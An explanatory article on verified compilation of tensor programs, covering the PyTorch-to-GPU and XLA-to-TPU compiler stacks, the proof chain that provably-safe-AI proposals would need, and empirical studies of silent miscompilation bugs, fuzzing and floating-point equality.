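# Verified compilation of tensor programs and the closed parts of the machine-learning software stack

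## From model code to chip: the layers and the claim to be proved

Verified compilation means proving, in a form a machine can check, that a compiler's output does what its input specifies. In machine learning the input is a tensor program, one whose values are tensors, which are arrays of numbers laid out along one or more axes. A tensor's rank is its number of axes, and its shape is the list of their lengths. A table with 2 rows and 4 columns has rank 2 and shape (2, 4). A batch of 32 images, each 224 pixels square with 3 colour channels, has rank 4 and shape (32, 3, 224, 224). A neural network is a long tensor program, mostly matrix multiplications with simpler operations in between.

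Developers usually write these programs in Python. The chips that do the arithmetic, chiefly NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), execute machine code. Between the two is a stack of compilers, prebuilt libraries, drivers and firmware, and an error in any part of it can change the result without warning. A miscompilation occurs when the compiler finishes normally but produces a program that computes something different from its source. An ordinary user who encounters one gets wrong numbers. Anyone who wants to rely on a proof about the Python program has a more basic problem, because the proof does not by itself cover the machine code that the chip executes.

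### What the safety proposals prove

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that powerful chips should run only proof-carrying code, meaning software that comes with a formal proof that executing it will satisfy a given specification. They use "provable contract" to mean secure hardware that checks compliance with a specification before it permits an action, such as a drone's take-off, a DNA synthesiser's next job or a GPU's next program. AI would do the hard work of finding the proofs. Checking them is easy enough that the verifier for Metamath, a language for writing proofs, takes 300 lines of Python. People would then have to understand only the specification and the verifier. Omohundro's *Regulating AGI* presents the same idea as a successor to liability law, which he expects artificial general intelligence to make obsolete.

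*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider family of methods with three components: a world model (a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings), a safety specification, and a verifier. The formal definition represents the AI system as a policy π, a function from the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. The specification ψ assigns each pair of a policy and a world model m a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or bounds ψ(π, m). The definition does not represent the software that turns a description of π into activity on a chip. In its prose, the paper calls more broadly for a guarantee that covers the agent together with "other physical, hardware, and software components".

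Both papers discuss hardware at length. Tegmark and Omohundro cover tamper detection, the erasure of keys when someone opens a device, and a published attack in which a hidden capacitor on a chip slowly charges and then opens a back door. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware, and they recommend a hierarchy of proved components that reaches down to the microprocessor. Neither paper discusses compilers, and the closest example is an AI system that translates C into Rust and has to show that the two programs are equivalent. A tensor compiler needs the same property for a different pair of languages. They remark that equivalence becomes harder to define when the source and target have very different structures, which applies fully to tensor compilers.

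The size of the gap depends on whether the proof is about source code or machine code. George Necula, who introduced proof-carrying code in the 1990s, attached proofs to machine code so that the recipient did not have to trust the compiler. Tegmark and Omohundro use the vocabulary of source code, writing of packages, subroutines and functions with their own proofs, and of programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. If the proof is about source code, somebody must also prove that the translation to machine code is correct. Checking a proof about machine code requires an exact mathematical description of every instruction, and no complete public description exists for NVIDIA's GPUs. Tegmark and Omohundro expect deployed systems to be mostly conventional code extracted from neural networks, but the difficulty remains because they intend that code to run on GPU servers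 too.

Published critics of formal verification have mostly addressed other problems. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, criticises the demand for proofs that a DNA sequence is safe for humans, which he regards as far beyond present biology, but he broadly favours using AI to write verified software. Dickson comes closer in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that the software on the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 would not fail through its own bugs. Dickson points out that this guarantee did not cover a short circuit or a defective transistor in the lander's computer. His concern is the gap between programs and the physical world, though a good part of the difficulty lies between one program and another.

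### One small computation, layer by layer

Take softmax(xW), the calculation with which a language model typically turns its internal state into probabilities for the next piece of text. Let x have shape (2, 4) and W, the learned weights, shape (4, 3). The matrix product z = xW has shape (2, 3). Softmax then works on each row separately:

softmax(z)ⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

The entries in each output row are positive and sum to 1. For instance, a row of three zeros becomes (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The table shows how this expression gets from PyTorch, the most common framework for writing neural networks, to an NVIDIA GPU. The labels P0 to P8 name the successive forms of the program.

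| Step | Goes in | Comes out | Who writes the software | Source public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the model | a design | P0: Python source | model developer, on top of PyTorch | PyTorch yes, the model often not |
| Graph capture (TorchDynamo) | Python bytecode | P1: computation graph | PyTorch project | yes |
| Rewriting and fusion (TorchInductor) | captured graph | P2: smaller graph of merged operators | PyTorch project | yes |
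| Kernel generation | merged operators | P3: Triton or CUDA code | PyTorch project, kernel authors, NVIDIA's library teams | mostly, but not NVIDIA's main matrix library |
| Compilation to PTX | kernel code | P4: PTX | Triton and LLVM projects, or NVIDIA for CUDA | Triton and LLVM yes, NVIDIA's CUDA compiler no |
| Assembly (ptxas) | PTX | P5: SASS | NVIDIA | no |
| Driver launch | SASS, arguments, launch size | P6: program in GPU memory with a launch command | NVIDIA | in part |
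| Firmware | launch command | P7: work scheduled on configured hardware | NVIDIA | no |
| Silicon | instructions and data | P8: physical execution, result in memory | NVIDIA designs the chip | no |

In Python the whole computation is one line, `torch.softmax(x @ W, dim=-1)`, where `dim=-1` applies the softmax to each row. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, starts from the bytecode that the Python interpreter produces for this line. According to *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the component TorchDynamo analyses the bytecode while the program runs and extracts the tensor operations into a computation graph, whose nodes are operators and whose edges are the tensors passed between them. Here the graph has two operators, a matrix product and a softmax. TorchDynamo also records guards, which are conditions such as "x has shape (2,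 4)" under which a later call may reuse the graph. If the guards omit a necessary condition, the program can run an outdated graph on new data.

TorchInductor, the next component, replaces softmax with five simpler operations: find the row's maximum m, subtract it, take exponentials, add them up, and divide. Subtracting m leaves the fraction unchanged because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, exp(−m). It also prevents overflow, since exp(100) is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, while the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. This rewrite is sound in exact arithmetic, but computers round, and what counts as equal under rounding is a separate question.

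The next step is fusion, which merges several operators into one kernel so that intermediate values stay on the chip. A kernel is a function that many threads on the accelerator execute at once. If the five operations ran as five kernels, they would make eight full passes over memory, five to read a tensor of z's size and three to write one. The fused kernel needs two, one to read z and one to write the result, provided a row fits on the chip. Fusion makes the computation much faster, but nobody can inspect the intermediate tensors any more. Production graphs are far larger than this one. Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026), in *XLA from the Trenches*, sampled around 200,000 graphs from Google's TPU fleet and found that more than 40% had over 10,000 nodes, even counting each fused kernel as one node. Some single fusions contained thousands of operations.

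For the softmax part, TorchInductor writes a kernel in Triton, an open-source language for GPU code. One group of threads handles one row. Triton works on blocks whose length is a power of two, so the row of three numbers occupies a block of four, and the kernel has to fill the spare place with −∞, whose exponential is 0. If a faulty compiler filled it with 0 instead, the row of zeros would give 1/4 in each position, the three outputs would sum to 3/4 rather than 1, and the program would finish without reporting an error. PyTorch commonly hands the matrix product to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed matrix library, which is distributed as a prebuilt binary. In that case, outsiders have no readable kernel code for half of our expression.

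The Triton compiler passes its kernel through LLVM, an open-source compiler toolkit, which emits PTX, NVIDIA's documented virtual instruction set. PTX assumes unlimited registers and includes an instruction that approximates powers of two. To compute an exponential, the compiler multiplies the exponent by log₂e and then applies that instruction. NVIDIA's assembler, ptxas, turns PTX into SASS, the code the GPU executes. The assembler assigns physical registers, reorders instructions and fixes their timing for one generation of chips. The driver copies the SASS into GPU memory and queues a launch command with the addresses of z and the result and the number of thread groups, which is two here. If that number were one, the second row of the result would keep whatever the memory held before. Firmware on small processors inside the GPU manages the circuits that execute the SASS.

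Google's TPUs have a different chain with a similar outline. Cano and colleagues describe it as starting with HLO, a graph of operations on whole tensors. Next comes LLO, which specifies loops over tiles and transfers between memories, and then bundles of instructions that drive several units of the chip at once.

### Semantic preservation, link by link

What each step has to deliver is semantic preservation. Write B(P, v) for the set of behaviours that program P can show on input v, where a behaviour is an output, an error or a failure to terminate. A translation from source S to target T preserves semantics if

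for every input v and every behaviour b: if b ∈ B(T, v), then b ∈ B(S, v).

In short, B(T, v) ⊆ B(S, v). The inclusion runs one way because a source program may leave choices open, such as the order in which a sum adds its terms. The compiler may choose one of the allowed options, but it must not add a behaviour that the source rules out. Since a Python program returns tensors and SASS leaves bytes in memory, the definition also needs a fixed rule for reading those bytes as a tensor.

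Let φ be the safety specification, treated as a condition on single runs. A proposal for proof-checking chips then needs a claim in the form of a chain.

- C0: every behaviour of the Python program P0 satisfies φ.
- C1: whenever the guards hold, every behaviour of the captured graph P1 is a behaviour of P0.
- C2: every behaviour of the rewritten and fused graph P2 is a behaviour of P1.
- C3: every behaviour of the kernel code P3, including any library kernels it calls, is a behaviour of P2.
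- C4: every behaviour of the PTX program P4 is a behaviour of P3.
- C5: every behaviour of the SASS program P5 is a behaviour of P4.
- C6: the driver loads exactly P5 and launches it with the arguments and launch size that P3 assumes, so that P6 adds no behaviour.
- C7: the firmware leaves code and data unaltered and keeps other programs out of that memory, so that P7 adds none either.
- C8: the silicon carries out each instruction as the instruction set defines it.

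Inclusion is transitive, so C0 to C8 together imply that the chip's behaviour satisfies φ. If any one of them is unproved, the chip may still satisfy φ, but we have no proof that it does. Suppose φ requires every output row to sum to 1 within a small tolerance, and we have proved everything except C5. The other eight proofs don't rule out an assembler that drops a synchronisation instruction from this one kernel, so that some threads divide by a sum that other threads have not finished computing. The rows would then no longer sum to 1, although all eight proved statements would still be true.

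Bounding the probability of error at each link suits miscompilations badly, because they are often deterministic. The same program fails on the same input every time, and an adversary who knows the triggering input can supply it on purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues use a similar bound for world models: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe relative to it is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

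Neighbouring links must also use the same definition of the language between them. A proof that Triton's compiler is correct under one definition of PTX does not combine with a proof about ptxas under another. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that many components of AI systems have no formal specification at all. Plain inclusion preserves only conditions that can be checked on each run separately, but Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that compare several runs, such as the requirement that a secret never influences a public output. If a source program may return any of several values, a compiler that always picks the value equal to the secret satisfies inclusion but leaks the secret.

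### Four kinds of evidence for a link

*Testing* runs source and target on sample inputs and compares the results, so a pass covers only those inputs. Even the tiny x above, stored as 16-bit numbers, has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take roughly 10²² years. Google's XLA compiler has more than 40,000 unit test definitions, which expand into well over a million test executions per run, but Cano and colleagues report that silent miscompilations still escape. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. They put standardised tests at level 2 and automated search for failing inputs at levels 4 and 5, and they ask for level 8 or higher.

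*Translation validation* checks the compiler's output instead of trusting the compiler. After each compilation, a separate checker receives the source S and the target T and tries to prove B(T, v) ⊆ B(S, v) for all inputs v. A proof covers every input, but only for that pair of programs. If the checker fails to find a proof, it rejects the output, even though the output may be correct. Each new output would need its own validation, and torch.compile produces code while the model runs. A new tensor shape, compiler version or GPU generation can yield new machine code from the same Python line. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof checking would hardly slow a computer down, because the operating system could remember which programs it has already checked, but this would not remove the need to check new machine code.

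*Equivalence checking* checks whether two programs compute the same function, whatever their origin. An engineer might use it to compare a hand-written softmax kernel with the five-step definition, with no compiler involved. It can also serve as the core of a translation validator, but equivalence is stricter than correct translation, which requires only that the source allow everything the target does. If the source leaves the order of addition open and the target fixes one, the translation is correct even though the two programs are not strictly equivalent.

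A *verified compiler* comes with one proof, made in advance, for all programs:

for every source S: if the compiler accepts S and returns T, then B(T, v) ⊆ B(S, v) for every input v.

The compiler may refuse a program, but any translation it produces is correct, so its output doesn't need checking after each run. The proof covers the compiler's own code, so whoever writes it needs that code and has to repair the proof whenever an optimisation changes. Outsiders cannot write such a proof for ptxas because they don't have its source, but they could conceivably validate its output if they had an adequate description of SASS.

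### The trusted computing base

Each of these methods has a trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not check. Tegmark and Omohundro want it to contain only a specification that people understand and a verifier of a few hundred lines. That list is almost complete for the statement "this program text satisfies this specification", lacking only the computer that runs the verifier. But if only C0 is proved, the trusted computing base for "this GPU's behaviour satisfies this specification" also includes TorchDynamo, TorchInductor, Triton, LLVM, cuBLAS, ptxas, the driver, the firmware and the chip.

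Proving a link removes some of these from the list and adds other things. A validator for the step from Triton to PTX would remove the Triton compiler and LLVM, but it would add the validator, any solver whose answers it accepts without a checkable proof, and the formal definitions of both languages. A mistake in a definition is serious because the proof would then be valid for a language that the next layer does not implement. The exchange is worthwhile when the additions are smaller and more open to inspection than what they replace. For the step from PTX to SASS, one could base the definition of PTX on NVIDIA's published manual, but the definition of SASS would have to come largely from reverse engineering, and that reconstruction would join the trusted computing base.

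## How often tensor compilers produce wrong programs

The risk from an unproved step between Python and the chip depends on how often compilers make mistakes. Researchers have looked for these mistakes by studying the bug reports of open-source compilers and by generating programs until a compiler fails. Both methods keep finding compilers that finish normally but produce programs that return wrong numbers, though neither gives the probability that a given compilation is wrong.

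### What the bug trackers record

Shen, Ma and colleagues published *A comprehensive study of deep learning compiler bugs* in 2021, and it is the reference point for later work. They classified bugs in three compilers, TVM, Facebook's Glow and Intel's nGraph, by symptom, root cause and the compilation stage at fault. Li and colleagues count 151 bugs with wrong output among the study's 575, or 26.3%. Crashes were the largest group, at 59.37% according to Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers*. No whole number of crashes out of 575 gives that percentage (341 gives 59.30% and 342 gives 59.48%), so the later papers evidently count the sample differently. Either way, crashes outnumbered wrong outputs by a little over two to one.

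Those three compilers receive a finished computation graph. torch.compile has to extract its graph from running Python code, which adds further sources of error. To study torch.compile, Li and colleagues collected 2,542 closed reports containing the term "torch.compile" from PyTorch's issue tracker, dated April 2023 to April 2025. They removed 581 feature and help requests, 379 reports about other components, and 1,329 about crashes, memory leaks and other failures without wrong output. Of the remaining 253, developers had not confirmed 93, another 34 were duplicates, and 10 had no clear root cause. The other 116 were confirmed bugs in which the compiled model gave wrong output without any exception or warning.

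Li and colleagues classify 37.9% of these bugs as operator-related, 33.6% as memory-related and 19.8% as graph-related. The other ten bugs belong to none of these types.

| Where the bug arises | Bugs | Share | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators: rewriting into simpler operators | 21 | 18.1% | the simpler operators compute something different |
| Operators: generating low-level code | 23 | 19.8% | numerically unstable code or wrong precision |
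| Memory: operations that overwrite a tensor | 25 | 21.6% | the compiler loses track of shared memory |
| Memory: layout of tensors | 14 | 12.1% | no check that the next operator accepts the layout |
| Graph: capturing the program | 18 | 15.5% | incomplete tracing of the user's own functions |
| Graph: reusing an earlier graph | 5 | 4.3% | guards omit a necessary condition |
| Other: settings (5), precision (3), outside libraries (2) | 10 | 8.6% | various |

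The largest group involves views, which are tensors that share memory with another tensor. If y is a view of x and the program overwrites y, then x should change too. A compiler that has lost track of the connection updates only y. One bug in the smallest group came from a missing guard. The model adds 1 to a counter at each call and uses it to read the next entry of the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, because the guards did not track the counter and the compiler reused an outdated graph.

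PyTorch's developers treat such bugs as serious. In the year to April 2025, they labeled 296 reports high-priority. Of these, 138 concerned torch.compile, and 57 of those described silently wrong output, almost exactly as many as described crashes.

*Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in TorchDynamo, the component of the same compiler that captures the graph. The study covered closed reports from June 2024 to June 2025 that carried the component's label and linked to a code change fixing the bug. Language models made a first classification, which two of the researchers reviewed. Of the 123 bugs, 88 caused crashes, 7 caused timeouts and 28 gave inconsistent results, so fewer than a quarter were silent.

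Most of the conflict disappears once we compare similar samples. Li and colleagues kept only silent bugs, so we cannot use their 116 cases to estimate what share of all bugs is silent. In their high-priority sample, 57 of 138 bugs (41%) were silent. That share is inflated because developers are more likely to label a bug high-priority if it corrupts results unnoticed. Their filtering steps imply a much lower share for reports in general, since 253 of 1,582 reports about bugs in torch.compile (16%) concerned wrong output.

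Whether a bug is silent also depends on the component. TorchDynamo imitates the Python interpreter, and when it mishandles an unusual object or a nested function, the result is usually an error message. Only 23 of the 116 silent bugs arose in capturing or reusing graphs. Most came from later stages, where a tensor can hold wrong values and still be valid. Yuan and colleagues add that explicit failures are easier to notice and report, so their sample probably underrepresents silent bugs.

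They also found that developers often fix the reported case without fixing its cause. In one example, the compiled program ignored a user's custom equality test when evaluating "not equal", and the fix covered only that situation. Yuan and colleagues then had GPT-5 write 170 small tests based on the known root causes and ran them on a later PyTorch release. Of these, 23 failed. Developers have confirmed 15 of the failures as bugs and tagged two of the 23 as silent.

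### Differential testing and random programs

Bug trackers contain only the bugs somebody noticed. Researchers look for others with differential testing, which runs a program twice on the same input, in two ways that should agree, and reports any difference too large to be rounding error. Usually one run uses the compiler and the other does not, but researchers can also compare two optimisation levels or two kinds of chip. The method needs no formal specification, because the second run supplies the expected answer.

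It does need a tolerance. If a and b are the two outputs, Shen and colleagues report a bug when

maxᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ| > 0.001

so that the largest difference at any position decides. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing*, use the same absolute limit together with a relative one of 1%. Such limits suit outputs of ordinary size and fail badly on small ones. Suppose a softmax spreads its probability evenly over 10,000 possible outcomes, so that each receives 0.0001. A faulty compiler that returned 10,000 zeros would be off by only 0.0001 at every position, and the test would pass.

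The programs for these tests generally come from a fuzzer, a tool that generates test inputs automatically. For a tensor compiler, each input is a computation graph. Operators joined at random rarely form a valid graph because their shapes are incompatible. The fuzzer NNSmith uses a constraint solver to find compatible shapes. Reprise, a fuzzer by Feng and colleagues, adds one operator at a time and derives each output shape from existing inputs.

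A valid graph may still leave most of the compiler untested. One optimisation in TVM applies only where a program rearranges the axes of two tensors and then joins them, a pattern that random graphs rarely contain. In twelve hours, NNSmith exercised 24.75% of the branches in TVM's optimisation code. Shen and colleagues therefore extract such patterns from the compilers' own tests, 942 from TVM and 2,116 from ONNX Runtime, which optimises and runs models in the ONNX exchange format. Their tool, OATest, inserts the patterns into graphs generated by NNSmith and adds padding, reshaping or type conversion where the pieces don't fit. In two weeks on each compiler, it found 56 previously unknown bugs, of which developers have confirmed 42 (36 crashes and 6 inconsistencies).

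Reprise found 25 new bugs in TVM, PyTorch and ONNX Runtime, of which 15 caused crashes and 10 produced wrong output. In one of the ten, the program takes a softmax, adds up the probabilities and rounds the sum down to a whole number. PyTorch's compiler replaces the sum with the constant 1, which is correct for real numbers. In floating-point arithmetic, however, the sum can fall slightly below 1, and rounding down then gives 0 where the compiled program gives 1. PyTorch's developers confirmed this as a bug.

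Li and colleagues tested five fuzzers on 77 of their 116 bugs, those that had an identifiable patch and could be reproduced on ordinary hardware. A fuzzer was counted as finding a bug if one of its tests failed on the version before the patch and passed on the version after it. NeuRI and WhiteFox found 12 each, DeepConstr 6, and Opera and NNSmith 4 each. Together they found 26 different bugs (33.8%) and missed the other 51.

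The fuzzers missed all 15 graph-related bugs in the benchmark. Four of those needed a different check from the usual single comparison. The counter example is of this kind, because its first four outputs are right and a fuzzer that runs the compiled model once will not detect the bug. Most of the others involved features that the fuzzers hardly ever generate, such as ordinary Python logic around the tensor operations. For 13 of the operator bugs they missed, the fuzzers had used every operator involved, but never with the extreme value or unusual parameter that triggers the bug.

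Li and colleagues then had a language model mutate 341 of PyTorch's own tests according to the patterns in their collection, after checking that none of the original tests revealed a silent bug. The mutated tests revealed 23 new silent bugs. Developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority. One bug made 1 + 1 equal 2 + i for complex numbers under certain conditions.

Differential testing finds only disagreements. If both routes contain the same fault, their outputs match and the test passes, however good the program generator is. PyTorch without its compiler still runs GPU kernels that have gone through NVIDIA's assembler, and it relies on the same driver and firmware as compiled PyTorch does. Comparing a GPU with a CPU removes much of this overlap, but rounding differences are larger, so the test needs a looser tolerance. When two outputs differ, someone still has to establish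 which one is wrong, or whether the language leaves the program's result undefined.

### Google's search inside XLA

Google can look deeper because it owns the compiler, the chip and many of the programs that run on it. The tests of its XLA compiler for TPUs expand into nearly 200,000 cases across different number types, shapes and layouts. Cano and colleagues give two reasons why bugs still get through. First, the compiler chooses how to fuse operators, how large to make each tensor's tiles and how to buffer them, and there are far too many combinations to test. Second, some errors show up only as slower or unstable learning late in a training run, and such runs are too expensive to repeat for every change to the compiler.

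Cano and colleagues began their own search with a random program generator, which picks an output shape, then an operator that could produce it, then the inputs that operator needs. The generated graphs exposed isolated faults but did not resemble real models, so the team turned to an autotuner that Google already ran every day. It compiles a kernel with many different tile sizes and keeps the fastest version. The team made it compare each version's output with that of the default configuration. The autotuner tries unusual settings, where compiler faults tend to go unnoticed, and the extra check adds almost no overhead. However, the check cannot detect a fault that affects the default and the alternatives alike.

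In the third stage, AI agents took over much of the work. They read the source code of one part of the compiler and write tests for it. They mostly use simulated TPUs and keep real ones for confirmation. Other agents check that a failing test was a legal program, reduce it to a minimal example, draft a patch and review one another's patches. Human maintainers must approve every change. Without guidance, the agents targeted crashes, which are the easiest failures to recognise, and the engineers had to steer them towards silent errors.

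False alarms were a problem throughout, and early runs produced many more of them than real bugs. Cano and colleagues consider even a 5% rate fatal, because engineers who have spent hours on a false alarm stop reading the reports. Random inputs often cause false alarms. For example, the square root of a negative number gives NaN ("not a number"), which never equals itself, so two identical results appear to differ. Overflow can instead hide a real bug, because two calculations that both end in infinity appear to agree even if one is faulty. The team now works backwards through each graph to find ranges of input values that keep every operation within bounds.

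Once a model gives wrong output, engineers still have to find the faulty operation among tens of thousands. Google's tool cuts the graph into separate kernels and tests each against an unfused version and a slower software reference. Engineers would normally look inside a kernel by splitting it and storing the intermediate values, but splitting changes the generated code and can make the bug disappear. This happened with a bug in which the compiler had skipped a rounding step. To avoid this, the tool steps through the intact kernel on the chip and reads the registers.

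By the time of the paper, this work had led to fixes for over 142 bugs, the vast majority of them silent, and 103 more fixes were under review. The low-level emitters, which write code for the TPU's main cores, accounted for 43% of the bugs. Graph simplifiers and rewrites accounted for 25%, parts that adjust precision or emulate number formats for 14%, code generation for the separate SparseCore units for 10%, and handling of custom kernels for 8%. A proof covering every graph rewrite would therefore not have prevented most of these bugs. The percentages partly reflect which parts of the compiler the agents chose to target, so they do not show how bugs are distributed across the whole compiler.

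### A wrong write, worked by hand

One bug that the agents found and repaired involves a program that writes a value v to position i = 5 in an array x of 300 numbers. This operation is called a scatter. The index i has the type int8, an 8-bit integer that can hold whole numbers from −128 to 127.

TPUs are built to work on many positions at once, so the compiler replaces the single write by a comparison across the whole array. It creates a list c of all positions, 0, 1, 2, …, 299, and computes for every position k

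out[k] = v if c[k] = i, and x[k] otherwise.

This is correct as long as c[k] really equals k. The faulty compiler gave c the same type as the index, and int8 cannot count to 299. After 127 the count jumps to −128, climbs back up, and reaches 0 again at position 256:

| Position k | 5 | 127 | 128 | 255 | 256 | 261 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c[k] stored as int8 | 5 | 127 | −128 | −1 | 0 | 5 |

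Since 261 − 256 = 5, the comparison succeeds at positions 5 and 261. The program writes v to both, overwriting the original value of x[261]. The fix converted the index to a 32-bit integer before building c.

The fault is easy to miss in testing. In an array of 300 entries, an index from 0 to 43 causes a second write 256 places further on. An index from 44 to 127 gives the right answer, because the second position would lie beyond the end of the array. If the array has 256 entries or fewer, no index from 0 to 127 causes a second write. Reprise limits every axis of the tensors it generates to 32 entries. A fuzzer with that limit would miss this bug unless it merged several axes into a long one.

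### Failures in production

Two of the faults that Google's autotuner detected also reached customers. In the first, a compiler update fused a convolution with a reduction, an operation that combines many values into one, such as a sum. The fused kernel visits the same piece of output several times. It should store a partial sum on the first visit and add to it on later visits, so partial sums of 3 and 4 give 7. Whenever one particular loop ran only once, the compiler left out the record of which pieces the kernel had already visited, to save a few bytes. But another loop ran twice, and its second pass overwrote the result of the first, leaving 4 instead of 7. The customer's evaluation metrics fell by a factor of 100. The daily test had flagged the fault a few days earlier, but the fix was not ready.

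The second customer ran a nearest-neighbour search, which retrieves the stored items most similar to a query. About 30% of the top-ranked results went missing without any error message. The kernel packed several blocks of data together but prepared its output buffer only for the first block, when it should have done so at every block boundary. Because of the first incident, the team already took such findings seriously, and it was already working on a fix. The fix brought the share of correct results among the top 1,000 back above 99%.

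XLA has also caused problems outside Google. Cano and colleagues cite *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by engineers at Anthropic in September 2025, as a report on infrastructure faults and an XLA miscompilation on TPUs. They use it as evidence that such errors can degrade a live service's answers, which users may well mistake for a weakness of the model.

Compiler bugs can also affect training. According to Li and colleagues, a bug in torch.compile kept the language model OLMo from converging, or settling on a good solution. The title of the corresponding report in PyTorch's tracker describes only a change in evaluation results during training with torch.compile in version 2.7.0. Poor convergence has many possible causes, including bad data and an unsuitable learning rate, so a team has little reason to suspect the compiler first.

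### Why the counts are not error rates

These numbers don't give the probability that a compiled program is wrong. Calculating that would require the number of programs compiled and the number compiled wrongly, and the second is unknown because the errors are silent. The 142 bugs at Google are a count of faults in the compiler, and one fault may affect a single unusual program or thousands of production models.

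Uneven reporting also distorts the proportions. If users reported nine in ten crashes but only one in ten silent errors, for example, the 88 crashes and 28 inconsistencies in TorchDynamo would represent about 98 crashes and 280 silent errors. Excluding the 7 timeouts, the silent share would rise from 24% to 74%. Nobody knows the true reporting rates, so the true shares could be very different from the observed ones.

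Fuzzers introduce a distortion of their own by finding the same fault again and again. Feng and colleagues ran NeuRI for 10,000 programs on each of three compilers. It produced 127 crash reports for TVM, which came from only four defects with 82, 23, 19 and 3 reports. They express this concentration as an effective number of defects,

(total reports)² / (sum of the squared reports per defect) = 127² / (82² + 23² + 19² + 3²) ≈ 2.1

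so the run was about as varied as one with two equally common defects. For ONNX Runtime, 276 reports came from two defects, and one of those caused 98.6% of them. Raw failure counts therefore reveal little about how many things are wrong with a compiler. The calculation also covers crashes only, because wrong outputs leave no error message by which to group them.

The autotuner finds many of its bugs in configurations that no customer currently uses, so counting them overstates the harm being done today. Google's compiler engineers initially doubted that these bugs mattered, but the compiler picks its defaults by estimated speed, and an unused configuration can become the default when the estimates change. To judge a bug's severity, the agents insert a check into the faulty part of the compiler and compile representative production models to see whether any of them reaches that code. The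 paper does not report for how many of the 142 bugs a production model did.

All of these counts also depend on what the researchers could access. The academic studies use public trackers and open-source compilers, and Google examined a compiler that it owns. Two of the 116 bugs in torch.compile were in the Triton compiler, one layer down. None of the studies examines ptxas, NVIDIA's driver or its firmware, and their absence from the statistics is not evidence that they have fewer bugs.

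## What it means for two tensor programs to be equal

Differential testing treats two outputs as the same if they differ by less than some tolerance, but a proof of semantic preservation needs a definition of which outputs the source program allows. This is fairly easy to define for programs that compute with whole numbers. It is harder for tensor programs, because they mostly use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of nearly every operation, and most of the optimisations that make a GPU kernel fast change the rounding.

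### Why the order of a sum matters

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant binary digits, 24 in float32 and 11 in float16. Between 2048 and 4096, float16 can represent only even numbers. Take the sum of 2048, 1 and 1, rounding after each addition:

(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048 + 1 = 2048

2048 + (1 + 1) = 2048 + 2 = 2050

In float16, the exact value of 2048 + 1 lies halfway between the adjacent representable numbers 2048 and 2050. The usual rule rounds such ties to the number whose last binary digit is 0, here 2048. So (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, while 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050, which means that floating-point addition is not associative. The same happens in float32 when the gaps between representable numbers are large relative to the number being added. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸, which comes out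 as 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ gives the correct 10⁻⁶.

Every entry of a matrix product is a sum, and parallel hardware reorders such sums because adding strictly left to right would leave most of the hardware idle. One thread that adds 4,096 numbers must do 4,095 additions in sequence. If many threads add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, they finish in 12 rounds. Kernels usually combine the two methods. Each thread adds a stretch of numbers in order, and the threads then merge their partial sums. The best length for a stretch depends on the chip and the shape of the tensor, so tuning a kernel for new hardware changes the order of the additions.

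One could define the source's sum as "these numbers, added in any order". In the example, B(S, v) would then be {2048, 2050}, and the compiled program could return either. But such sets grow quickly, since there are 34,459,425 ways to add ten numbers two at a time, even if a + b and b + a count as one. The definition also doesn't cover optimisations that change the formula as well as the order. Most work on the subject uses one of four other standards.

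### Four standards of equality

*Bit-for-bit equality* requires both programs to return the same bits for every input. Anything proved about the source's output then holds for the target's output without adjustment, and checking for this equality misses only the bugs that both programs share. However, this standard rules out reordering a sum, subtracting the maximum in softmax, and merging a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues observe in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2026) that optimised kernels almost never match their reference versions bit for bit, since most optimisations reorder arithmetic to distribute it among threads.

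*Equality within an error bound* requires the outputs to differ by at most ε at every position, where ε may depend on the input. For sums, numerical analysis offers a standard worst-case bound. Let u be the largest relative error of a single rounding to the nearest number, which is 2⁻²⁴ in float32 and 2⁻¹¹ in float16. If s is the exact sum of n numbers and ŝ is the computed one, then in any order of addition, and barring overflow,

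|ŝ − s| ≤ γ · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), with γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

as long as (n − 1)u is less than 1. For 4,096 positive numbers in float32, γ is about 0.00024, so the result is within 0.024% of the exact sum. Adding in pairs does much better. Each number then passes through only 12 additions, so 12 replaces n − 1 and the bound falls to about 0.00007%.

In float16, (n − 1)u is almost 2 for the same 4,096 numbers, and the formula gives no bound. A float16 program that adds 4,096 ones from left to right returns 2048, half the correct answer, because 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048. Numbers with opposite signs can cause large relative errors even in short sums, because the bound grows with their absolute values and not with their total. For example, 2048 + 1 − 2048 gives 0 instead of 1 in float16, which is within the formula's error bound of about 4.

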